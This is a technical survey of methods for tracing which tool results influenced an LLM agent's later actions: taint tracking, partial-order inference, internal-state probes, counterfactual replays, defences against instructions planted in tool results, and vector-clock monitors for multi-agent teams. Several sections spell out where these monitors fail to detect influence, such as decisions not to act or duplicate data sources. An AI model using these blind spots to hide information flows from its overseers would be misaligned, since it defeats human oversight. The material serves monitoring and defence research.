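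TaintBench labels each scenario according to what it was designed to produce. Two of the researchers reviewed all the scenario templates and a selection of runs, but nobody ran experiments to establish the influence in each run. When the agent was Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547, partly because the model resisted some of the planted text and those scenarios still counted as influence that NeuroTaint had missed.

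On two benchmarks from other research groups, NeuroTaint and the baseline scored almost the same. Those benchmarks label unsafe actions, not influence, so the scores aren't evidence for or against the TaintBench result.

### One hidden order behind many runs

*De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares many logs of the same task, whereas the methods described so far examine one log at a time. It assumes that the task has a hidden partial order, which fixes the sequence of some actions and leaves the rest free, and that each log is one sequence consistent with that order. If two actions appear in both orders across successful runs, the task probably does not require either order.

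In their example, an agent sets up a server in a cloud service. It creates a private network first and starts the server last. In between, it creates a subnetwork and a security group in either order, and sets the group's access rules at some point after creating the group. Only three of the 120 ways to arrange these five actions fit the hidden order.

The method, BPOP (Bayesian Partial Order Planning), starts with a probability for every possible hidden order and updates these probabilities with each log. To define the starting probabilities, it gives each action a list of K random numbers and puts action x before action y if x has the larger number in every position. If x has the larger number in some positions and y in others, the two actions are unordered.

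The update needs the probability of a log under a given hidden order. An action is ready when everything that must precede it has happened. Let S(x) be the number of remaining actions that must come after x, and r the number of actions that remain. If x is ready, the probability that it comes next is

(1 − ε) · (1 + S(x))^β / Σ (1 + S(y))^β + ε / r

where the sum runs over all ready actions y. An action that is not ready has only the probability ε / r, which allows for mistakes in the log. A larger β makes the agent more likely to start with actions that many others are waiting for. Multiplying these probabilities step by step avoids counting all the arrangements that fit the hidden order, which quickly becomes impractical.

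The supplier report shows how the evidence accumulates. With ε set to zero, three possible hidden orders give these probabilities:

| Hidden order | One log, abc | Two logs, abc and bac |
|---|---|---|
| a before b before c | 1 | 0 |
| a and b both before c | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| no constraints | 1/6 | 1/36 |

A single log favours the strictest order, and the second log rules it out. BPOP therefore needs varied logs, which Li and colleagues obtain by having different language models carry out the same task. Without this variety, BPOP can treat a habitual order as a required one. An assistant that opens prices.csv first 90% of the time, only because of alphabetical order, has a 35% chance of doing so in all of ten runs. Those ten logs would favour a fixed order of the reads over a free one by 1,024 to 1.

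Li and colleagues tested BPOP on agents' cloud tasks and on recorded scientific workflows, which are programs with declared dependences. One workflow has 22 steps and five recorded executions, and another has 41 steps. BPOP recovered the dependences more accurately than the methods they compared it with, including some from process mining, a field that reconstructs business procedures from event logs. Software that followed the recovered order used substantially fewer tokens and less time than an agent that planned every step again.

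For the workflows, "accurately" means in agreement with the declared dependences, which describe the task rather than the knowledge of whoever carries it out. BPOP does not model the context window. If an agent creates the subnetwork first, the result is in its context when it writes the request for the security group. An agent that works in the opposite order writes the same request without that result. BPOP assigns both runs to the same hidden order, which is correct for the task but does not record the difference in what the two agents knew.

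More data makes this worse for a monitor meant to protect the salaries. Suppose half of all successful runs send the message before reading salaries.csv and half send it afterwards. Each new log strengthens the conclusion that the two actions are unordered, although in every run that sent the message afterwards, the assistant wrote to an outsider with the salaries in its context. A hidden order inferred from many runs can be used to detect that an agent did something unusual, or that two steps could have run in parallel, but it can't replace a record of what was in one agent's context.

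### Signs of the graph inside the model

A model's internal states might contain evidence that the log lacks. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) recorded the vectors passed between the layers of Qwen3-32B while it handled simulated customer-service requests. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the vectors from the ends of two tool calls to predict whether the first call's result had supplied an argument of the second.

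The probe's score is how often it ranks a true edge above a pair with no edge, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.869 on 1,129 pairs of calls. Most of that score was available without looking inside the model. The positions of the calls alone gave 0.792, and adding the tools' names and the overlap between the texts raised it to 0.830.

The true edges came from a copying rule: some string of at least four characters from the first result had to appear in the second call's arguments. The probe was therefore trained to predict copying, and its score reveals nothing about steered choices. However, it did not respond only to the particular values. Replacing one identifier in a result with another valid one left the predicted graph almost unchanged, while emptying a result changed it considerably. (Only 32 of the 120 replaced identifiers were ones that a later call would have used, which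 makes the first half of this comparison less certain.)

Sun and Kazakov also copied internal states from one run into another. This shifted the probe's later predictions towards the other run's graph, but the model still made the same tool call. So they claim to have found a representation of the graph, not a mechanism that controls behaviour. A monitor using the probe would also need the model's internal states, which ordinary logs don't contain.

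### A message that nobody sent

Suppose the supplier report task also includes asking the supplier for a lower price. The assistant reads prices.csv and then salaries.csv, where it finds that pay stops in June for the department that uses the goods. It doesn't message the supplier, and finishes with "The report is ready." It made that choice because of the salary data, but none of that data appears in anything it wrote.

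None of these methods would record the dependence. Value matching has no value to match, and the probe scores only pairs of calls. BPOP would treat the log as an arrangement of the two reads. AgentArmor attaches its edges to tool calls and has no event for the end of a run. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation because the system can't handle attacks that make an agent stop. NeuroTaint checks for steering only when the agent is about to use a sink, so it runs no check when the agent decides against using one.

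Treating every decision as an event, including the final answer, can narrow the gap. A model produces some output at each decision, so if it doesn't send a message, it does something else. Suppose that after reading the salaries, the assistant gives its final answer with probability 0.95 and sends the message with probability 0.05, but without them the probabilities would be 0.2 and 0.8. The salaries then influenced the final answer, and a monitor should not move the salary read to after it. If the assistant had opened contracts.csv instead of giving its final answer, the same comparison would apply to that call.

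NeuroTaint's question could be extended in this way, but it would take many tokens. A run of 100 decisions with one result after each contains 4,950 pairs of an earlier result and a later decision. At the benchmark's average of 457 tokens per question, checking every pair would take about 2.3 million tokens, and real agents have longer histories.

A yes-or-no question would also miss some influence. Suppose the salaries raised the assistant's probability of finishing from 0.6 to 0.95. The answer to "would it still have finished without them?" is probably yes, even though they made finishing more likely.

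The answer is a prediction based on the log. An assistant that had forgotten about the message could have produced the same log. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to run the assistant again without the salaries and see whether it sends the message.

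## Removing a result and rerunning the agent

To test whether the salaries made the assistant finish without contacting the supplier, someone can rerun that one decision with the salaries removed. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses this kind of rerun in ContextEvo, a system that revises how an agent's software manages its context. Li, Xu and colleagues keep everything before the decision the same as in the recorded run, edit only the context the model receives at that point, and sample the same number of decisions from the original and edited contexts. Rerunning the whole task would be harder to interpret because later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit.

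This comparison leads to a definition of influence. Let h be the context before a decision D, let r be one result in it, and let h∖r be the same context with r removed or replaced. The influence of r on D is

δ(r, D) = ½ · Σ |P(D = d | h) − P(D = d | h∖r)|

where the sum runs over every possible decision d. The value is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if the two contexts never lead to the same decision. In the example, the assistant finished with probability 0.95 and sent the message with probability 0.05, compared with 0.2 and 0.8 without the salaries, so the influence is 0.75.

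With a tolerance ε, a monitor treats r as having no influence on D if δ(r, D) ≤ ε. The measure also equals the largest change that the edit makes to the probability of any group of decisions. With ε = 0.01, removing the salaries could change the chance of writing to an outsider by at most one percentage point, whatever the wording of the message. (The distance is a standard one in statistics, but its use as a rule for reordering agent logs is a proposal derived from the definitions, not established practice.)

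The answer depends on the edit. Returning an empty file instead of salaries.csv separates the effect of the file's contents from the effect of opening it, although an empty file may prompt the assistant to look elsewhere. Substituting other plausible salaries can show whether the particular figures mattered, but a single substitution can miss their effect. For example, if the assistant acts differently only when the highest salary exceeds 4,000, replacing 4,200 with 4,500 won't change its actions.

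As with voting over orders, someone also has to decide which differences between messages matter. If any change in wording counted, almost every result would look influential.

### Unchanged replays as a control

A model can produce different actions from the same context, so when an altered replay differs from the log, the alteration may not be the cause. Suppose an assistant has to open two files and picks the first at random. About half the altered replays would differ from the log even if the deleted result had no bearing on the choice. A sound test compares the altered replays with fresh replays of the unaltered context, because the log records only one of the actions the model could have produced.

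*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) builds this control into a test of whether models can repair failed agent runs. The agents work in a simulated back office of an online shop, where a tool always returns the same output for the same state and arguments. To return to a given step, the software re-executes the recorded actions and checks that every observation matches the record byte for byte. A model that has read the failed run then chooses one step and one replacement action. The software executes the replacement and lets the original agent continue from there five times. It does the same with the agent's own action at that step, which Canale and Soulis call a placebo. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo.

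Canale and Soulis used 62 failed runs, keeping only those that the agent seldom rescued when they restarted it just before its first irreversible action (3.5% of the time on average). Yet when they restarted the runs at random steps and repeated the original action as a placebo, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Anyone who compared a repair only with the recorded failure would have credited the repair with successes that also occur without it.

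The control also has to start from the same step as the altered replay. The placebo succeeded only about 4.5% of the time at the steps chosen by Grok 4.7, the highest-scoring model, far less often than at random steps. So it would have been wrong to subtract one average placebo rate from every score.

ReplayRCA replaces an action and measures whether the whole task succeeds. A monitor measuring the influence of a result would instead replace the result and look at the next decision, but the control works the same way. The two sets of replays should also run at about the same time, since Canale and Soulis note that models served over the internet change. Otherwise, the monitor could mistake the effect of a model update for the influence of the result.

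### How many replays are enough

The simplest case is a decision that never varies while the context stays the same. If n altered replays also produce that decision every time, the true rate of change could still be above zero. The highest rate p that is consistent with the replays at the usual 95% level satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Altered replays without a change | Rate of change that remains possible |
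|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If removing the salaries changed the decision 14% of the time, all twenty replays in a test would still give the same decision about once in twenty tests. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, a monitor needs 299 replays without a change.

If the decision varies between replays anyway, the monitor has to estimate two rates and compare them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% at the 5% significance level, it needs roughly 390 replays of each kind. With only five of each, as in ReplayRCA, individual comparisons are very noisy. If both true success rates were 50%, a gap of at least 60 percentage points would appear by chance about 11% of the time. Canale and Soulis reduce this noise by averaging over 62 runs, but a monitor judging one pair of events in one log can't do that.

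A run of 100 decisions contains 4,950 pairs, and testing each pair with 299 altered replays would take about 1.5 million model calls. The monitor would therefore have to reserve the test for a few decisions, such as payments and messages to outsiders.

Access to the model's token probabilities reduces the number of runs needed. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang et al., 2026) uses open-weight models to score a fixed tool name or argument directly, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Two passes through the model, one for each context, are enough to compare the probability of the recorded action. The change in that probability is only a lower bound on δ, because the probabilities of other actions may have changed more. The comparison is also harder when the model reasons before it acts, because the action's probability then depends on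 which reasoning the model happens to write.

A defence that works while the agent is running can afford very few replays. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, use one per condition to detect instructions that an attacker has planted in a tool result. Before a proposed action takes effect, their software restores the context and asks the model again under four conditions:

| | Original result | Result with suspected instructions cut |
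|---|---|---|
| User's request | Would the model propose the action again? | Does the action survive the cut? |
| Probe question | Does the text try to control the agent, and towards what? | Does that effect disappear? |

The probe question also asks the model to quote the controlling passages, and the software cuts those passages from the result. Replays reuse stored tool results, and the software doesn't carry out any tool calls the model proposes during them. Two proposals match only if they name the same tools with the same arguments. The main signal is the difference along the top row, where the user's request stays in place and only the result changes. AgentSentry also tracks the scores over three successive tool results, because a planted instruction can take effect several steps after the agent reads it.

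No attack succeeded in Zhang and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, and the defence intervened wrongly in 2.1% to 5.2% of harmless runs, depending on the model. But with one replay, the action always "survives" in the unchanged condition, because the software takes its reference action from that same replay, so the unchanged condition can't measure random variation. This matters more for gradual influence than for planted instructions, if those tend to switch an action on or off. If the salaries raise the probability of finishing from 0.6 to 0.95, and the only alternative is sending the message, one altered and one unchanged replay differ 41% of the time, while two unchanged replays differ 9.5% of the time through random variation alone.

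AgentSentry also leaves ordinary facts in place. A salary is not an instruction, so it would stay in both versions of the result, and the test could not show that the assistant had copied it into a message.

### Later decisions

A result can affect a much later decision directly, if the model reads it again at that point, or through something the agent wrote or did in between, such as the assistant's note "I will offer 4,200". Deleting the salaries but keeping the note measures their direct influence on the message to the supplier, which may come out the same. Deleting the salaries and rerunning the assistant from that point measures their total influence, because the note and the message may both change.

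In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) held the steps in between fixed. They ran Llama-3.1-70B on 80 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which an agent moves around a house and handles objects. Before the agent's second action, they asked it to write a step-by-step plan, which stayed in its history. They then replayed the same actions and observations without the request and the plan, and discarded whatever the model would have done next. Before each action, they compared the model's internal vectors in the two versions, using one minus the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if both point in the same direction.

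Averaged over 15 layers, the difference was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. It fell by a similar factor in all six task types. On 20 tasks with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068. Before the plan, where the two histories were identical, the difference was below 10⁻⁸, so the replay software did not cause the later differences.

The first figure may depend little on the plan's content. Removing an exchange also shortens the history, shifts the positions of later tokens and changes the course of the conversation. Mehta and Datta did not test replacing the plan with filler text of the same length or shuffling its steps, so they can't separate these effects from the effect of the plan's content.

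The difference may also have dropped at the second action because some of the plan's content had moved into later text. By then, both histories contained the agent's first response after the plan, including its written reasoning. The agent had written that response with the plan in its context, so even the history without the plan could contain parts of it. The difference would shrink whether the plan had stopped mattering or its content had moved into the response. If the content had moved, a monitor would still have a dependence to consider, because the plan would affect the second action through the first response.

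With Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it acts, the difference grew over the run in an exploratory set of 15 tasks, reaching about 0.13 at the last actions measured. These runs were longer and used another model, so the comparison shows only that the rapid drop doesn't always occur. Reasoning text also complicates the method. When Mehta and Datta removed earlier reasoning from only the version without the plan, the two versions already differed before the plan existed, so any such edit has to apply to both.

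The measure also compares internal vectors, not the probabilities of actions. A large difference between the vectors may leave the agent's choice unchanged, while a small one may change a choice that was close. Experiments connecting the measure to behaviour were inconclusive. Adding the measured difference to the model's internal state had no reliable effect on success, and neither did reinserting the plan at later steps. In 31 runs that a judging model rated as departing from the plan, the difference usually became small before the first departure. But it also became small in runs generally, so this is weak evidence that the decrease led to the departures.

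In a separate test, Mehta and Datta shortened the history during the run. The agent completed 56.7% of 150 runs with its full history and 22.0% when it kept only its general instructions and the last four messages. Keeping the plan as well gave 20.7%, and adding occasional reminders of it gave 24.7%. The shortened history also lacked old observations and actions, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing plan. Mehta and Datta report no margins of error because they no longer had the results for individual tasks. The drop is still a reason not to delete a message just because its measured effect has faded.

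*Bridge Evidence*, by Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), measures total influence instead. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B answered questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times, and each search added up to ten new documents to its context. For each document the agent had read, the researchers reused the record up to that point, deleted the document and let the agent continue. This produced 23,322 comparisons from a sample of 1,000 questions. Their score combines the changes in the quality of the final answer, in how well the next query found the relevant documents, and in the number of turns.

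In one case, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. It found a passage that gave the governor's name, Linda Lingle, but not her party. A reader with only this passage could not have answered the question, but the agent needed the name for its next search. On the combined score, 36.8% of the documents helped the agent, but nearly all of these (35.7% of the total) did not improve the answer of a separate model that read only the document and the question. A document's apparent relevance to the question is therefore a poor guide to whether it affected the agent's next step.

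Mukhopadhyay and colleagues do not report any reruns in which nothing was removed. They set the model to choose its most likely output each time, which removes most of the randomness, but they acknowledge that some remains. Answers improved slightly on average when a document was missing, although individual answers often got much better or much worse. One explanation is that many deletions changed the course of the search, whatever the document said. Deleting a document also moves the ones below it up the list, and the order of the same material can affect a model's choice.

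The 36.8% share doesn't estimate how many documents influenced a decision. A document that made the agent do worse counts as unhelpful under the score, even though the agent's actions still depended on it. If deleting a document leads to a different query that works equally well, the score may not change. A monitor would have to compare the queries themselves to detect the difference.

Whether to use direct or total influence depends on how the monitor uses the answer. If it draws an arrow for each direct influence and follows the arrows, it can keep the salaries before the note and the note before the message, even if removing only the salaries has no direct effect on the message. An arrow for total influence links the salaries straight to the message but doesn't show which step carried the information.

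### Two results that say the same thing

Both kinds of test can fail when two results contain the same information. For example, the Hawaii agent read early in its search that Lingle was the first Republican governor since 1962, so deleting a later passage about her party changed nothing.

Suppose salaries.csv has a backup copy, and the assistant reads both files before it writes to the supplier. The invented numbers below give the probability that the message mentions 4,200.

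| Salary files in the context | Probability of mentioning 4,200 |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 |
| Only salaries.csv | 0.9 |
| Only the copy | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

Removing either file alone does not change the probability, but removing both lowers it by 0.8. A monitor that tests one result at a time therefore finds no influence from either. More replays would not correct this mistake, because each test accurately measures the effect of removing one file while the other remains in the context.

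An interaction term measures what the single tests miss. Write v(S) for the probability when the context contains the results in S. For two results it is

I = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

I is zero when each result has its own separate effect. For the two salary files it is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. Two results that work only together, such as an encrypted file and its password, would give a positive value. Removing either one from the full context changes the decision, so tests that remove a single result find both. Tests that started from an empty context and added one result at a time would miss them.

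Liao and colleagues measured such interactions in 450 constructed tasks in which a model had to choose the next tool call. Each task had eight pieces of information, and the researchers scored the model's support for the reference action with each of the 256 possible subsets. Some pieces came from sources allowed to determine the action, while others, such as an old preference the user had since changed, were unauthorised and suggested something else.

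In one task, the user authorised two bags for a flight, while an old preference called for four. Qwen3-4B chose two when it had all the information. When the researchers removed the authorisation, it chose four, and when they also removed the old preference, it chose two again. The old preference had no visible effect while the authorisation was present. The case also shows that removing results as a group can hide the influence of one of them. Removing both pieces left the answer at two, even though removing the authorisation alone changed it.

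Liao and colleagues tested four models under two conditions: removing one authorised piece of information, and removing that piece along with all the unauthorised ones that competed with it. The model's chosen tool or argument differed between the two conditions in 24.6% of 12,120 comparisons. In 2.4%, the model was right with all the information present, wrong without the authorised piece, and right again when the competing pieces were also removed. The tasks deliberately included conflicting information, so these rates do not carry over to ordinary agents.

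When Liao and colleagues averaged over many incomplete contexts, unauthorised information took part in interactions somewhat more than chance would predict. Near the complete context, this excess disappeared. With stricter controls that compared pieces playing the same role, it reversed, so the excess may have arisen because the information competed with the reference action, regardless of whether it was authorised. For a monitor, the difference between complete and incomplete contexts matters more than the excess itself. Reordering a log changes what is in the context at each decision, so an influence that is invisible in the recorded order can appear in another.

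Testing every subset soon becomes impractical, because twenty results have more than a million subsets and each might need hundreds of replays. In contexts with 12 or 16 pieces of information, Liao and colleagues used tests of single pieces and pairs to select eight pieces for full analysis. The selection kept 92% of the unauthorised pieces in the 12-piece contexts and 88% in the 16-piece contexts. Simple tests also predicted fairly well whether an action would change. A measure based on the change in the score alone did slightly better than the interaction measure, and combining the two helped only a little. Single removals are therefore a reasonable first step, but they don't justify a swap when another result could contain the same information.

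### Independence after a particular history

The two salary files also show why a fixed list of independent pairs can fail. Reading salaries.csv affects the message only if the assistant has not already read the copy. In the early 1990s, Shmuel Katz and Doron Peled described a more flexible relation for concurrent programs, called conditional independence, in which two actions can be independent in some circumstances and dependent in others. Under this rule, a log u x y v can be reordered to u y x v only if x and y are independent after the history u.

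Let b be the read of salaries.csv, b′ the read of the copy, and c a message that mentions 4,200. Assume the assistant was told to read both files and write to the supplier in any order, so only the wording of the message is open. The three actions have six possible orders.

| Rule for each read and the message | Classes of equivalent orders | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Always independent | all six orders | 1 |
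| Always dependent | bb′c = b′bc; cbb′ = cb′b; bcb′; b′cb | 4 |
| Independent only if the other copy is already in the context | bb′c = b′bc = bcb′ = b′cb; cbb′ = cb′b | 2 |

A monitor that tests single removals on the recorded order bb′c ends up with the first rule. It moves one read past the message, which is harmless because the other copy still comes before the message. Then it moves the second read too, relying on a test it ran when both copies were in the context. In the resulting log, the assistant mentions 4,200 before it has read any salaries. Under the third rule, the monitor would retest the second swap in its new position, and the test would fail.

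The third rule separates orders by whether the assistant had seen the salaries in any form before it wrote the message, which is the distinction that matters. The second rule does this too, but it also separates orders that differ only in which copy came first or whether the second copy came later. The second rule is therefore stricter than necessary for this purpose, but it needs no replays.

Conditional independence takes more work to test because each swap creates a history that may never have occurred. The original log can't show what the model would do with that history, so the monitor has to assemble it and run the model on it to test the next swap. The recorded tool results must also still be valid in the new order, which requires the environment test. The software can check this by re-executing the actions in a deterministic simulation like ReplayRCA's, but usually not in a real mailbox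 or bank account.

The test can also give different outcomes for two histories that the monitor has already merged. The histories bb′ and b′b contain the same results, but the model reads them in a different order, so b′b followed by c needs its own test. If the outcomes differ, either the two reads were not independent or the monitor has to treat the difference as within its tolerance.

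## Messages between agents and what each agent could have known

Replays take a lot of compute because they have to establish what a model would have done with a different context. When several agents share a task, a monitor can answer many questions about order without replays, because an agent can't react to another agent's action until information about that action enters its context. The monitor can therefore swap the order of two events in different contexts unless a chain of messages connects them.

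### Happens-before

Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined the relevant relation in 1978. He describes a system as a set of processes that communicate by messages. Each process is a sequence of events, and sending or receiving a message is also an event. An event x happened before an event y, written x < y here, if one of these conditions holds:

1. x and y belong to the same process, and x comes first.
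2. x is the sending of a message, and y is the receipt of the same message.
3. There is an event z such that x < z and z < y.

Two different events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. Lamport explains x < y to mean that x could have affected y. The definition doesn't use physical time, so one event can occur an hour before another and still be concurrent with it if no message connected the two.

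The natural choice for agents is to treat each context as a process and keep its events in order, as under the cautious rule. A sub-agent with its own context is a separate process, and the instructions it receives are a message from its parent. A slow tool that runs in the background can also be a process, with the request and the result as messages.

### Ten orders of five events

Suppose two agents now share the supplier report. Agent A has three events and agent B has two:

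- a₁: A reads prices.csv.
- a₂: A sends B a note about the prices.
- a₃: A reads salaries.csv.
- b₁: B emails the supplier.
- b₂: B receives A's note.

A log that merges the two sequences can place B's two events among A's three in 5!/(3!·2!) = 10 ways. Only seven of these orderings are possible, because B can't receive the note before A sends it.

| Position of b₂ | Orders | Number |
|---|---|---|
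| Before a₂ (impossible) | b₁b₂a₁a₂a₃; b₁a₁b₂a₂a₃; a₁b₁b₂a₂a₃ | 3 |
| Between a₂ and a₃ | b₁a₁a₂b₂a₃; a₁b₁a₂b₂a₃; a₁a₂b₁b₂a₃ | 3 |
| After a₃ | b₁a₁a₂a₃b₂; a₁b₁a₂a₃b₂; a₁a₂b₁a₃b₂; a₁a₂a₃b₁b₂ | 4 |

The three impossible orders could appear in a log only through an error, such as unsynchronized clocks, so a monitor has no reason to treat any of them as a different run from this one.

In all seven possible orders, A's sequence is a₁a₂a₃ and B's is b₁b₂. With several agents, two orders of the same events are equivalent if every context has the same sequence of events in both. This is the swap rule with concurrent events as the independent pairs. Swapping neighbouring concurrent events can turn any order that respects happens-before into any other such order, so the seven orders form one class. Two agents with ten events each and no messages between them have 184,756 possible orders, all in one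 class.

The company's rule from the first example, which forbids outside messages once the assistant has read salaries.csv, does not fit this class. A monitor that applies the rule to the merged log as though one agent had done everything raises an alarm for a₁a₂a₃b₁b₂ and accepts the other six orders. But the salary read and the email are concurrent in all seven, so no message could have carried a salary from that read into the email. The rule therefore has to depend on which events happened before the email rather than on their order in the log.

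### Why sending and delivery are separate events

If a log recorded the note as a single event m that both agents take part in, A's sequence would be a₁, m, a₃ and B's would be b₁, m. Only two orders would be possible, a₁b₁ma₃ and b₁a₁ma₃. Both put B's email (b₁) before A's read of the salaries (a₃), and happens-before would link them through m. This would wrongly imply that the email could have led A to open the file, even though B sent nothing to A. A single event suits a telephone call, where both sides are present and information can pass in both directions, but not a message left in a mailbox.

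Recording only one end of the message causes other mistakes. If the log records only when A sends the note, B's email comes after the note in three of the seven orders and seems to draw on it. If the log records only when B receives the note, A's read of the salaries comes before the note in four of the seven orders, so A appears to have written to B with the salaries in its context. In both cases, the monitor could wrongly conclude that an agent used information it did not have.

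A message may also wait in a queue after it reaches the receiving agent's machine, so the log has to record its delivery to the context as well as its arrival, as with tool results.

### Vector clocks

Lamport's logical clocks give each event a number without using physical time. Each process keeps a counter, advances it between events and attaches its value to every message. A process that receives a message moves its counter past the attached value. If event x happened before event y, x has the smaller number. But x can also have the smaller number without having happened before y, because concurrent events get numbers too.

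A vector clock keeps one count for each process instead of a single number. At each event, a process adds one to its own count. When it receives a message, it first sets each count to the larger of its own value and the message's value. The resulting counts show how many events from each process are in the event's past, including the event itself.

| Event | Lamport clock | Vector clock (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
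| a₁, A reads the prices | 1 | (1, 0) |
| a₂, A sends the note | 2 | (2, 0) |
| a₃, A reads the salaries | 3 | (3, 0) |
| b₁, B emails the supplier | 1 | (0, 1) |
| b₂, B receives the note | 3 | (2, 2) |

One event happened before another exactly when their vectors differ and no entry in the first event's vector is larger than the corresponding entry in the second's. The email, with vector (0, 1), and the salary read, with vector (3, 0), are concurrent because each vector has one entry larger than the other's, even though the email's lower Lamport number could suggest that it came first. A monitor with these vectors can recover the partial order even from a log whose lines are out of order. If the software did not record vectors, the monitor can compute them from the sequence of each agent's events and identifiers that match sends to receipts.

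### What a process can know

In *How processes learn*, Chandy and Misra (1986) also start from the rule that every context must have the same sequence. They call two runs x and y isomorphic with respect to a process p, written x [p] y, if p has the same sequence of events in both. If this holds for every process, y is a rearrangement of x. They consider only facts that have the same value in all such rearrangements, and Leucker requires the same of a monitor's verdicts.

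They then define process p as knowing a fact in run x if the fact is true in every possible run y with x [p] y. At the end of the example, A doesn't know whether B has received the note, because A's own sequence is the same either way. B knows that A has sent it, but not whether A has since opened the salary file.

Their main theorems describe how this knowledge changes. If a process comes to know a fact that depends only on other processes, it must have received a message in the meantime. Sending a message can't give the sender such knowledge, but it can take some away. Before A sends the note, A knows that B hasn't received it, and afterwards A can't be sure. Longer chains of knowledge, such as "B knows that A knows", require a corresponding chain of messages.

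Chandy and Misra warn that most of these results fail if the formal model includes time or replaces knowledge with belief. Both limits apply to language-model agents. An agent that waits ten minutes for a reply can learn something from not receiving one. A language model can also overlook what its context implies, or correctly guess something it could not have known. Two agents with the same instructions may act alike without communicating, so concurrent events can be correlated. The happens-before relation limits what an agent could have learned from another agent's particular choices during the run, but it does not show what the agent understood.

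### A merge while a failure report is in transit

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) applies these ideas to teams of agents. Its logic, CPL, lets a developer write conditions about what an agent could have learned by the time it makes a decision. CPL extends ZipperGen, a framework for coordinating agents introduced in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026).

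A ZipperGen developer writes one workflow for the whole team, and the software derives a separate program for each agent. Each branch or loop has one agent that decides which way it goes, and the software sends control messages to the other agents that need to know. Suppose agent A repeatedly tosses a coin and agent B must carry out one step for each round. Only A can see the coin, so B needs a message every round. These messages also let a monitor see from the log that B depends on A's decision, even when A sends B no other data. Bollig and colleagues prove that the derived programs can't deadlock, meaning the agents never end up waiting for each other forever. Their proof treats each model call as a black box and doesn't cover the quality of its answers.

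The code-review example for CPL has four agents. An Orchestrator sends a patch to a TestRunner and a Security agent, which work at the same time and may revise their reports. A Committer decides whether to merge the patch. It may merge it only if the tests have passed with no later failure visible to it, the security scan has cleared the patch with no later critical issue visible to it, and both results concern the version under consideration.

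In the difficult case, the required tests pass and the Committer receives the report. The TestRunner keeps checking, finds a failure and sends a second report. Before that report arrives, the Committer receives the proposal to merge and makes its decision. A monitor that orders events by when agents sent them places the failure before the merge and blocks the merge. CPL permits the merge because it evaluates the condition using only events the Committer could have known about when it decided.

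### The formal model

Bollig represents a run as a message sequence chart, a form of diagram that has an international standard for describing communication protocols. Each agent has a line with its events in order, and an arrow joins each sending to its receipt. A send without an arrow is a message still in transit. Formally, a chart is a tuple

M = (E, →, ◁, kind, pid, val)

where E is the set of events, → links each event to the next one of the same agent, and ◁ links sends to receipts. The function kind marks an event as a local action, a send, a receipt or a choice, pid gives the agent it belongs to, and val gives the values of that agent's variables just after it. The links must not form a cycle, and messages may overtake one another. Following the links forward gives happens-before, and x ≤ y means that x < y or the two are the same event.

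The main definition is the latest event of agent B that is visible from an event e:

last_B(e) = the last event f of B with f ≤ e

CPL builds its conditions from four operators, evaluated at an event e, and ordinary "and", "or" and "not".

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| @B.x | the value of the variable x at last_B(e) |
| @B(φ) | φ holds at last_B(e) |
| Yφ | φ held at the same agent's previous event |
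| φ S ψ | ψ held at some event in the same agent's history up to now, and φ has held at every event since |

The Committer's condition for the tests is then

@TestRunner.candidate = candidate ∧ @TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)

The first part checks that the latest visible test event concerns the version the Committer is considering. The second searches back through the TestRunner's own history from that event for a pass with no failure or new test episode after it. The TestRunner sets its status to "pending" when it starts on another version, so an old pass can't justify merging new code.

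If the Committer has received nothing from the TestRunner, directly or through others, @TestRunner(φ) is false for every φ, so the condition above blocks the merge. The condition "not @TestRunner(status = failed)" would instead allow the merge, because the negation of a false statement is true.

### The clock update and the proof

Each agent runs its own part of the monitor. It keeps a vector clock and a table with one row for every agent. The row for B records which conditions, and which parts of conditions, were true at B's latest visible event, along with any of B's variables that a condition uses. At each event, the monitor follows these steps:

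1. If the event is a receipt, compare the message's clock with the agent's own. Wherever the message has the higher count for some agent, copy that agent's row from the message. Then take the larger count for every agent.
2. Save the agent's own row from its previous event, and add one to its own count.
3. Update the agent's variables and evaluate every condition.
4. Store the results in the agent's own row.
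5. If the event is a send, attach the clock and the table to the message.

The monitor can evaluate φ S ψ without keeping the full history. It checks whether either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and φ S ψ held at the previous event.

Bollig proves that, at each event, the monitor computes the value that the definition assigns to the chart. The main step is to show that taking the larger count is correct when agent A receives a message. The events of agent C that A can see always form an unbroken stretch from the start of C's sequence, as do those the sender can see, and after the message arrives, A can see whichever stretch is longer. The theorem holds for every order of events that respects happens-before, so equivalent orders always get the same verdict. Bollig also checked the proof in Lean, except for the size bounds and some details of how software stores and evaluates the table.

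The monitor adds little overhead. In the code-review condition, it took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, excluding the time to encode and send the data, and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test, increasing the number of agents from 2 to 32 raised the extra data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes.

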